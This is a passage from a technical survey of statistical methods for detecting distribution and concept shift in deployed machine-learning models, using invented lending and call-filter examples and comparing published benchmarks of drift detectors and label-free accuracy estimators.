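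Another approach, described by Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The analyst labels the old records 0 and an equal number of new ones 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The classifier learns from the training set and predicts the labels in the test set. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than guessing, so its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of one half.

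With the invented mobile shares, the best rule based only on line type labels every mobile application new and every landline application old. This is right for 35% of new applications and 80% of old ones, so with 100 of each, its accuracy is 57.5%. If the analyst uses half of the 200 for training, the accuracy of random guessing on the other 100 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 57.5% is only 1.5 standard errors above chance. The direct comparison of all 200 gave a z-score of 2.4. The classifier test has less power here because half the data went into training.

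A classifier has an advantage when there are many columns and the analyst does not know which combination has changed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to distinguish research papers from different subject areas. With between 138 and 394 papers in the test set, the network had a power of 1.00 for all five pairs of areas, while the power of a fast version of MMD ranged from 0.24 to 0.97. A more flexible classifier can find subtler patterns, but it generally needs more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test.

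The classifier also helps explain a change. An analyst can check which columns it relies on and look at the records it most confidently labels as new. But if the data includes a date or a serial number, the classifier could use it to separate old from new perfectly without revealing anything useful. Ataei, Erdogdu and colleagues, in *Understanding Dataset Shift and Potential Remedies*, applied a classifier and KS tests to house sales in Iowa. In one trial they treated houses built up to 2000 as old data and later houses as new. The year of construction was bound to differ, so the useful result in such a trial is whether other columns, such as size or quality, differ too.

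### Changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes

All these tests can miss concept shift if they use only the inputs. In the invented nuisance-call example of concept shift, the filter's only input was the type of line, and mobiles made up 20% of calls throughout, so the distribution of inputs did not change. The PSI and the discrepancy are therefore both zero, and no classifier can tell old inputs from new ones.

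The analyst can detect the change only by also having outcomes. Nuisance calls rose from 14% to 26% of all calls, which gives an index of 0.09 for the outcome column alone, below the usual limit of 0.1. The index for the four combinations of line type and outcome is 0.37, because mobile nuisance calls rose from 6% to 18% of all calls and wanted mobile calls fell from 14% to 2%.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 artificial data streams from five families, in which P(Y|X) changed and P(X) was meant to stay the same. Tests on single input columns detected nothing in four of the five families. In the fifth, a fault in the program that generated the data had accidentally changed a column. MMD and other tests that combined inputs and outcomes detected the change in all five families. KS tests run separately on each input and outcome column,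 with a correction for the number of tests, missed it in two.

Pullu and colleagues suggest adding a model's predictions to the test when outcomes are unavailable. This cannot reveal a change that affects only P(Y|X), because an unchanged model gives the same predictions for the same inputs. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, the predictions do too. A lender that must wait three years for repayment data therefore can't use predictions to detect such a change sooner.

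When outcomes are available, it also helps to know whether the change is in the inputs, P(X), or in their relation to the outcome, P(Y|X). A joint test raises an alarm for either covariate shift or concept shift without distinguishing between them. Conditional two-sample tests check only whether P(Y|X) is the same in both samples. *What Changed?* (2026) describes a monitor that splits each detected change into these two parts.

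### Testing many columns at once

Suppose a lender tests 50 columns separately at the 5% level every month. Even if nothing has changed, it can expect an average of 2.5 false alarms a month. If the columns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 columns, a change in any one column counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given month to 5% or less, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. The invented rise from 20% to 35% among 100 applications has a p-value of about 1.7%, so it would count as significant if the lender tested only that column, but not if it tested all 50.

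Ba recommends a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/50 of 5%, the second with 2/50 of 5%, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as an alarm, and so do all the smaller ones. If the three smallest p-values are 0.05%, 0.15% and 0.25% and the rest are large, Bonferroni flags only the first column, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

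Neither correction covers repeated testing over time. A detector that checks 50 columns every day for a year has many more chances to raise a false alarm than one that checks them once. Sequential methods address this problem.

### Images, speech and the choice of representation

An image or recording consists of thousands of numbers, few of which mean much individually, so engineers usually convert it into a shorter representation before testing for a change. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) presents an influential early comparison of ways to do this.

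They used two standard collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). They altered the test images in several ways: adding noise, rotating and shifting the pictures, removing some or all images of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the alterations and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. They then drew between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set, tested for a change at the 5% significance level, and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. They ran MMD on no more than 1,000 images because it requires a lot of computation.

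| Test and representation | Shifts detected, 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS, outputs of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD, raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMD, outputs of an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier separating old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best overall method used an existing image classifier. For each image, the classifier gives ten probabilities, one for each class, and the researchers ran a KS test on each of the ten. Ten tests need a much milder Bonferroni correction than testing each of the 784 pixels of a digit would. The method is also convenient because an organisation that uses such a classifier already has these outputs.

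Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. Their result is compatible with the failures Pullu and colleagues later found, because most of the image alterations in the Rabanser study changed individual pixels or outputs, not just the relations between them.

Subtle changes were hard to detect even with large samples. The best method detected weak noise in only 10% of trials with 10,000 images. Removing images from one class is the closest parallel to a survey that loses people without landlines. The method detected this removal in 7% of trials with 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

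The tests also found a difference that nobody had introduced on purpose, between MNIST's original training and test images. Researchers commonly treated the two sets as coming from the same distribution, but the sixes leaned slightly further to the right in the training images. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference appeared to be harmless to the classifier.

Any shorter representation of the data can discard what changed. For example, telephone codecs can affect language identification less than speaker verification. A detector that used a language identification system's representation might therefore miss a change of codec that was causing a bank's speaker verification system to reject genuine callers.

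### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies have examined false alarms and running costs as well as detection. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with a public dataset on the incomes of about 30,000 people. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false.

| Cases a day | PSI, days with a false alarm (of 30) | KS | MMD | Classifier separating old from new |
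|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Singh used ten bins and raised an alarm when the index exceeded 0.2. With 50 cases, an index based on ten bins averages 0.18 by chance alone, so with 14 columns at least one was almost certain to exceed the limit. Adjusting the limit for batch size would have prevented many of these false alarms.

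Singh then gradually raised everyone's age by 5 to 20 years. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days after the change began, and the classifier on up to 46%. MMD, with its default settings, detected almost nothing, which illustrates the weakness of a joint test when only one of 14 columns changes. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the study's detailed counts do not support this, because they are the same with and without the correction at every batch size.

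Pullu and colleagues reached almost the opposite ranking on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added an artificial yes-or-no outcome and, partway through the data, changed the rule that produced it. When the new rule altered 5% to 10% of outcomes, a fast version of MMD flagged 80% of the affected blocks and 3% of the unaffected ones. When it altered less than 0.6%, MMD detected nothing.

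The KS test raised an alarm in every block, affected or not. Two columns held identification numbers for content and its owners. Because the researchers compared the first rows of the reference table with the first rows of each block instead of sampling at random, these numbers differed whether or not the rule had changed, and by more than three times as much as the outcome did. Leaving out such columns or sampling the reference table and the blocks in the same way would probably have helped, but the researchers tested neither. They also ran each scenario only once and set MMD's alarm limit using some of the data on which they measured its false alarms.

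Singh changed one input column, which suits a test of single columns, while Pullu and colleagues changed how an outcome depended on the inputs, which suits a joint test. The two studies therefore don't show that either test is better in general.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (November 2026), Almansour and Tonguz compared three open-source tools for detecting distribution shift in aerial images. They trained image classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others, using only the types of scene that the collections shared. There was a real problem to detect, because the accuracy of their smallest model fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other.

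Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, compare a group of new images with reference data. Almansour and Tonguz tried groups of 16, 32 and 64, and larger groups generally made the change easier to detect. On the collection where accuracy fell more, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares the share of data in each bin, needed larger groups. However, the main comparison counts only alarms on changed images, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

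The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, judges each image separately, and a single image contains much less evidence about a distribution than a group does. Its methods took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image but separated old from new images only moderately well, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.77.

Speed also depended on the software. Alibi-Detect ran the KS test faster than NannyML did. These timings exclude the wait for enough images to form a group, which could be much longer than the calculation if images arrive slowly.

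## Detecting a change as data arrive over time

An organisation that monitors a model repeats its comparisons as data arrive. If it tests an unchanged column at the 5% level every week and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Pooling all the data since monitoring began makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly, because successive results overlap, but it doesn't stop the growth. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that an analyst who applies the usual cutoff of 1.96 at every look still has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance is about 14% after five equally spaced looks and keeps rising with further looks. Medical trials often fix the number of looks in advance and raise the cutoffs so that the total chance stays at 5%, but a monitoring system usually has no planned last look.

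### False alarms and delay

Two quantities describe how well a detector works over time. The average run length is the average time until an alarm if nothing ever changes. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a lower alarm threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications a week, and 20% of the telephone numbers on them are mobile. The weekly share has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the lender tests each week for an increase at the 5% level, a false alarm occurs every 20 weeks on average. If the true share rises to 24% and stays there, the test takes about 4 weeks on average to detect it. At the 0.1% level, false alarms occur every 1,000 weeks, or 19 years, on average, but detection takes about 55 weeks.

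### Breaks at known and unknown dates

The economist Gregory Chow proposed a test in 1960 for a break whose date the analyst knows in advance, such as the day a carrier switches off the copper lines near a clinic. Stata's *estat sbknown*, a manual page for a statistics program, writes the test as a regression whose coefficients may change at date b:

y(t) = x(t)β + 1[t ≥ b] x(t)δ + error

The term 1[t ≥ b] is 0 before date b and 1 from then on, so δ measures how much each coefficient changes. If nothing changed, δ is zero, and the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient.

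In an invented example, the clinic averages 100 landline calls a week for 30 weeks before the date and 90 for 30 weeks after it, with a standard deviation of 15. The only coefficient is the average, and the statistic is

[10 / (15 × √(1/30 + 1/30))]² ≈ 6.7

This is above 3.84, the limit for significance at the 5% level.

An analyst who doesn't know the date of a break cannot pick the week that looks most like one and apply the same limit, because that amounts to testing every week. The usual solution is to calculate the statistic for every possible date except those near the ends, then compare the largest value with a higher limit. That limit is about 8.7 for one coefficient when 15% of the series is left out at each end. If the largest value were 6.7, the clinic's drop would no longer be significant. The best estimate of the break date is the one that makes the regression fit the data most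 closely. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for breaks at unknown dates and methods of estimating those dates among the major innovations of the previous 15 years.

These tests examine a completed series and have little power to detect a parameter that drifts slowly and continuously. They need outcome data only if the regression includes outcomes. Testing whether landlines still predict repayment requires repayment data, for example, but testing the clinic's call counts for a change requires no outcomes.

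### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up deviations that may each be too small to notice. After every new value x, the analyst updates a sum S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − baseline − allowance)

The allowance keeps small deviations from raising the sum. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long period without change does not build up a negative total that would hide a later increase. The analyst raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, and can run a second sum with the signs reversed to detect decreases.

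The table applies the method to invented weekly mobile shares, with a baseline of 20%, an allowance of 2 points and a threshold of 10 points. Its last column uses the previous week's share as the baseline instead, starting from 20%.

| Week | Mobile share | Share minus 22% | Sum, fixed baseline | Rise since the week before | Sum, previous week as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
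| 2 | 23% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | 7 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

With the fixed baseline, the sum passes 10 in week five and raises an alarm.

The allowance can be derived from likelihood ratios. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a form of CUSUM that multiplies these ratios. Each ratio measures how much more probable a new value is after a specified change than before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For normally distributed data, each term is proportional to the new value minus the midpoint of the averages before and after the change. An allowance of 2 points therefore suits a rise of 4 points, from 20% to 24%. If the analyst knows both distributions, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length, but the distribution after the change is usually unknown.

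For the lender with 100 applications a week, a standard approximation for normal data gives these results:

| Invented example: share rises from 20% to 24% | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly test, 5% level | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Weekly test, 0.1% level | 1,000 weeks | 55 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 10 points | 69 weeks | 5 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 20 points | 940 weeks | 10 weeks |

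With the higher threshold, CUSUM raises false alarms about as rarely as the strict weekly test but takes less than a fifth as long to detect the rise, because it combines evidence from successive weeks.

### Fixed and moving reference data

Comparing each week only with the one before removes this advantage. In the example, no weekly rise exceeds the allowance of 2 points, so the sum stays at zero. The share could rise at the same rate until it reached 99% in week 40 without triggering an alarm for the lender.

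The loss of landlines was much slower, at about a third of a point a month from late 2005 to late 2023. With a fixed baseline, the same allowance and threshold, and no sampling error, CUSUM would have raised an alarm in month 14, when the share had risen by less than 5 points. With the previous month as the baseline, the sum would have stayed at zero for all 18 years.

*Sequential change point tests based on U-statistics* (2019) describes a formal version of the fixed approach. The analyst starts with a historical sample that contains no change and, after each new observation, tests whether the data still follow that sample's distribution. The alarm limit is a curve that allows monitoring to continue indefinitely.

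A fixed reference also has a weakness, because it keeps registering an old change, which can hide a new one. Suppose the share of mobile numbers has climbed from 20% to 76% over many years, and a faulty web form then adds 5 points overnight. The sum measured from 20% is already far above its threshold, so the fault makes no visible difference, but a comparison with the previous few weeks could detect it.

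An organisation that expects slow change therefore needs a fixed old reference as well as a recent one. The model's training data are the natural choice for the old reference, since comparing new data with them shows how far conditions have moved from those the model learned. It makes sense to replace the old reference when somebody retrains the model or checks it against newer data, but not automatically every month.

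### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses the length of the recent reference from the data. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of the latest values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and tries different points at which to cut the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it raises an alarm and drops the older values. In the simplest version, the limit is

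√[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n

The user sets δ to control false alarms. With δ at 0.002, two parts of 500 values each must differ by about 17 percentage points to count as a change. With 5,000 values in each part, 6 points is enough. Most software uses a tighter limit that accounts for the data's variance.

The window grows as long as ADWIN finds no change, so ADWIN can detect a drift too slow to see from one week to the next. But it discards the older data each time it reports a change. Over 18 years it might report ten modest changes, and its window would no longer contain the early data needed to measure the total change.

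### A model's error rate

The drift detection method (DDM) watches how often a model is wrong. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, calculate the error rate p after i predictions and its standard deviation

s = √[p(1 − p)/i]

DDM stores the values of p and its standard deviation, s, from the point where p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and declares a change when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s. DDM then trains a new model on the cases that arrived between the warning and the declared change.

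Suppose a model has made 1,000 predictions with an error rate of 10%, and the rate then jumps to 20%. Ignoring random variation, DDM detects the change after about 240 more predictions. If the model had made 10,000 predictions before the jump, DDM would need about 640. DDM averages over every prediction since the last reset, so it responds more slowly after a long period at the lower error rate.

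Gama and colleagues tested the drift detection method (DDM) on electricity prices in New South Wales, where the market expanded while the data were being collected. A decision tree trained on all the earlier data misclassified 18.7% of cases from the final day. A tree trained only on the data DDM selected misclassified 10.4%, which matched the best of the 134 training periods the researchers tried. DDM detected no change in census data from a single point in time.

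DDM can raise frequent false alarms. Its threshold of three standard deviations corresponds to a confidence level of at least 99% for a single check, but DDM checks after every prediction and compares the result with the most favourable point so far. In simulations with DDM's default settings, *What Changed?* found false alarms in 80% of the runs that contained no change.

DDM always needs outcomes, because it cannot count errors without them. CUSUM and ADWIN can follow any series of values. If the series is the share of phone numbers that are mobile, they need no outcomes but can miss concept shift. If it is the model's errors, they need an outcome for each prediction and have to wait for it. In one experiment in *What Changed?*, a monitor detected concept shift after 1,300 records when outcomes arrived immediately, and after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 records late.

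### Bayesian change-point detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last change. The user first specifies how often changes tend to happen. If a change comes on average every 100 weeks, the chance of one in any week is 1%.

Each time a new value arrives, the method calculates how probable that value is under every possible run length, given only the data from that run. It multiplies this by the run length's existing probability, then splits the result between the possibility that the run continues and the possibility that a change ends it. Finally, it rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

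Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new run has just started. If this week's mobile share is 20 times as probable under a new run as under the old one, the odds of a new run rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 17%. If next week's share is 50 times as probable under the new run, the probability rises to 91%. This calculation leaves out the small chance of further changes.

The method gives a probability rather than an alarm, so the user must decide when to act. Adams and MacKay tried it on daily share returns, the dates of coal-mining disasters, and measurements from a well, where abrupt shifts mark different layers of rock. They assume that data within a run come from one unchanging distribution and that the parameters of successive runs are unrelated. Neither assumption suits the steady loss of landlines, which the method might represent as a series of short runs. Like CUSUM and ADWIN,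 it needs outcomes only if the data being monitored include them.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A betting test treats the evidence against "no change" as money. The analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. Under those odds no betting strategy can expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939 on which *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) bases its account of such tests, puts a limit on luck:

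P(wealth ever reaches 1/α, if nothing changes) ≤ α

If α is 5%, the analyst raises an alarm when the dollar has grown to $20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, whether the analyst checks the data once a year or after every observation.

The lender could bet that the share of mobile numbers has risen from 20% to 35%. Each mobile number multiplies the money by 0.35/0.20, or 1.75, and each landline number multiplies it by 0.65/0.80, or 0.8125. If the share is still 20%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

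0.2 × 1.75 + 0.8 × 0.8125 = 1

If the share is 35%, the dollar typically grows to $20 after about 50 applications. If the share has risen only to 25%, the bet tends to lose money and may never raise an alarm. As *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains, the choice of bet affects a test's power but not its guarantee. Analysts can guard against a poor choice of bet by dividing the dollar among bets on several possible shares.

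A change that comes late also takes longer to detect. After 100 applications with no change, the dollar has typically shrunk to less than half a cent, and it then takes about 140 applications at the new share to reach $20. Shin and colleagues' e-detectors solve this by starting new bets over time, but their guarantee is weaker. With an alarm limit of 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α observations. If α is 0.001, false alarms come on average no more than once every 1,000 observations, but over a long enough period one may become almost certain. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling the chance of ever raising a false alarm often means a longer delay.

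Monitoring with this guarantee also takes longer to detect a change than repeating an ordinary test. In *What Changed?*, a betting test took 20% longer. In a second experiment in the same paper, which included borderline cases, valid monitoring took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long on the clear cases.

Analysts often don't know the old distribution well enough to set fair odds. A conformal test martingale doesn't require them to, because it ranks each new observation among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the analyst knows the fair odds and can bet that some ranks will turn up too often. In the classical version, each new observation then joins the reference pool. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that observations from after a change gradually make later ones look normal, which weakens the evidence. Comparing each week only with the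 last causes a more severe form of this problem. Keeping the pool fixed avoids the problem but makes successive ranks depend on one another. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* changes the odds to restore the guarantee.

All the ranking methods assume that the order of the data carries no information as long as nothing has changed. Telephone data often break this assumption. Calls on office lines, for example, drop every weekend. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran such a test on real forecasts, where each error depends partly on earlier ones, and it raised alarms repeatedly. The alarms controlled an automatic correction, which amplified the disturbance it was supposed to prevent. Han and Qu recommend checking how a test behaves on data without a change before relying on its guarantee.

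### Benchmark evidence from 2026

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing changes, then introduced one change at a known point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. For each dataset, they chose the detectors' settings using the other six. The table covers a form of concept shift in which they relabelled all cases of one class as another. Recall is the share of changes detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

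| Detector | Recall, sudden change | Recall, gradual change | Precision, gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| ADWIN | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| CUSUM | 18% | 11% | 8% |
| DDM | 21% | 78% | 6% |
| GMA | 100% | 100% | 8% |

GMA, which uses a moving average of errors, caught every change, but 92% of its alarms for gradual change were false. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent results with older ones, had the best balance between catching changes and avoiding false alarms. Most detectors had lower overall scores on gradual changes. DDM's higher recall for gradual change is partly an effect of the scoring. The period in which an alarm counted as correct was twice as long, so a detector that raises many alarms was more likely to be right by chance.

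Precision was also low because each trial contained only one real change, which came after at least half the data had passed and so left plenty of time for false alarms. In other respects the test was easier than real monitoring, because outcomes arrived immediately and shuffling had removed seasonal patterns. As expected, the two detectors that work without outcomes were poor at detecting changes that affected only the outcomes. One of them, ABCD(X), detected 96% of sudden changes in which the researchers rearranged the input columns, but none of those in which they relabelled a class.

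When a detector tracks prediction errors, its results also depend on the model making the predictions. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran the same detectors with different prediction models on a simulated stream with gradual changes. The models included naive Bayes (a simple probability model) and a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive).

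| Model and detector | Records between false alarms | Delay, records | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes, CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes, DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree, ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree, CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree, DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

DDM had the fewest false alarms with one model and the most with the other, which may help explain why studies disagree about it. The delays cover only the changes a detector found, so a detector with a short delay may still have missed many changes. The published figures are consistent with a stream of only nine changes. If so, one more detection would lower the share missed by 11 percentage points.

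Iovine and colleagues tested detectors with default settings on 16 datasets. ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. Gradual changes were again harder to detect than sudden ones, and no detector was best on every measure.

In these tests, "gradual" refers to fairly short transitions. Those in the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues lasted between 500 and 2,500 records. The lender with 100 applications a week would receive 2,500 in less than six months, whereas the move away from landlines has taken more than 18 years.

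## Judging whether a change harms the model

A drift detector can show that new data differ from old data, but many differences do not affect a model's accuracy, and a test on the inputs alone can miss harmful concept shift. Engineers commonly use drift measures in place of accuracy measures, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that the two are only weakly related.

The direct way to measure harm is to compare predictions with outcomes, but outcomes can take years to arrive. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate a model's error with few or no new outcomes. They call cases with known outcomes labelled and the rest unlabelled.

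### Why the inputs alone cannot settle the question

Suppose the invented nuisance-call filter blocks a call only when it estimates more than a 50% chance that the call is a nuisance. At first it lets every call through, so it is wrong about the 14% of calls that are nuisances. Later, the mobile share rises from 20% to 30%. The table shows two possible explanations.

| Invented example | Mobile share of calls | Nuisance share, landline calls | Nuisance share, mobile calls | Filter's error |
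|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Later, if covariate shift | 30% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Later, if label shift | 30% | 42% | 74% | 52% |

The inputs are identical in the last two rows, so any calculation that uses only these inputs and the old labelled calls will give the same error estimate for both, even though the actual errors are 16% and 52%. More unlabelled calls would give a more precise measure of the mobile share, but would not show which explanation is right.

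*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the old labelled data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift leaves just one possible P(Y|X). Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data. So no method can work for every kind of shift, and one that is right under covariate shift can be wrong under label shift.

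### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

Most classifiers attach a probability to each prediction. If a model is 90% confident about 600 calls and 60% confident about 400, its average confidence is 78%, which is also the simplest estimate of its accuracy. That estimate assumes the model is calibrated on the new data, meaning that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right.

The nuisance-call filter is 90% confident that a landline call is wanted and 70% confident that a mobile call is. When mobile calls rise to 30% of the total, the filter's average confidence falls from 86% to 84%, which implies an error rate of 16%. This estimate is correct under covariate shift but far too low under label shift.

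Garg and colleagues point out that neural networks calibrated on old labelled data are seldom still calibrated on unfamiliar data. In their own method, average thresholded confidence, an engineer chooses a confidence level so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's known error rate. The share of new cases below the same level is the estimated error rate on new data. This estimate is accurate only if the share below that level still matches the error rate on the new data.

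For example, if a model gets 12% of old calls wrong and its confidence is below 70% on 12% of old calls, the threshold is 70%. If its confidence is below 70% on 25% of new calls, its estimated error rate on new calls is 25%. The method matches only the totals, so the calls below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. It assumes that the threshold that matches the totals on old data will also match them on new data.

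Garg and colleagues tested this on images and text, with shifts that included added noise, newly collected versions of standard datasets and unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that the method must still fail on some shifts.

Confidence can also mislead when one class is rare. Suppose a model labels 95% of medical scans healthy and 5% diseased. It is correct for 98% of the scans it labels healthy and 60% of those it labels diseased, but its confidence is 96% for both, which matches its overall accuracy. If the share it labels diseased rises to 20% and each label remains as reliable, its accuracy falls to 90% while its average confidence stays at 96%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) addresses this by calibrating the confidence separately for each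 class.

### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the old data about equally well and still give different answers on new cases. If they disagree more on new data than on old, that suggests the training data did not determine how to handle the new cases. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* uses this idea in a monitor called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

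Training thousands of separate networks would be slow, so D3M uses one network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class. The average over this distribution gives the model's normal prediction, and random draws from it give alternative predictions.

To calibrate the monitor, an engineer takes a batch of, say, 50 old cases that were not used in training. D3M draws 5,000 sets of alternative predictions for the batch, calculates how often each set differs from the normal predictions, and records the largest disagreement. It does this for 1,000 batches. After deployment, it repeats the calculation for each new batch and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement exceeds the 90th percentile of the recorded values. If nothing has changed, about one batch in ten should cause a false alarm.

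The researchers compared D3M with seven other methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. They trained a heart disease model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. They also tested a photo classifier on a newly collected set of similar photos, and a cancer classifier on tissue images from a hospital outside its training data. The table shows how often D3M and four of the other methods detected the shifts.

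| Method | Heart, 10 cases | Heart, 50 cases | Photos, 10 cases | Photos, 50 cases | Tissue, 10 cases | Tissue, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Classifier separating old from new | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% | 27% | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |

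Detectron also uses disagreement and did about as well as D3M overall. But unlike D3M, it needs the original training data and further training while it monitors. The need for training data could be a problem for a hospital that cannot keep copying patients' records to wherever the model runs.

D3M's results were inconsistent with small batches. For heart disease, it detected 25% of changes with 20 cases, a lower rate than with 10. With 50 cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. With 200 cases, it detected at least 99% of changes in all three tests.

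The published rates are probably higher than a new user would get. The researchers counted only runs in which D3M's false alarm rate on old data was below 10%, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. A user could make the same check before deployment. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate on harmful shifts, which a user cannot do for a shift that has not happened yet.

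In a test of harmless change, the researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to records from successive half-years up to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85, its performance clearly dropped. All the methods detected that change, so D3M's advantage in these records was fewer unnecessary alarms.

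D3M's theoretical guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. A new telephone codec fits this assumption fairly well, since callers still say the same words. Concept shift violates it. If the inputs keep the same distribution, so does the disagreement that D3M measures, and D3M cannot detect the shift.

The method can fail even when the assumption holds. If the deployed model is poorly trained, alternative models that fit the old data equally well may disagree as much about that data as about the new data. The researchers prove that, in this case, D3M's detection rate stays close to its false alarm rate, however many new cases it checks. A more accurate starting model makes this failure less likely.

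### When the outcome and a few inputs change together

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes an assumption called sparse joint shift. Under this assumption, the outcome and a small number of inputs may change together in any way, but the remaining inputs must keep the same distribution among cases that share the same outcome and the same values of the changed inputs.

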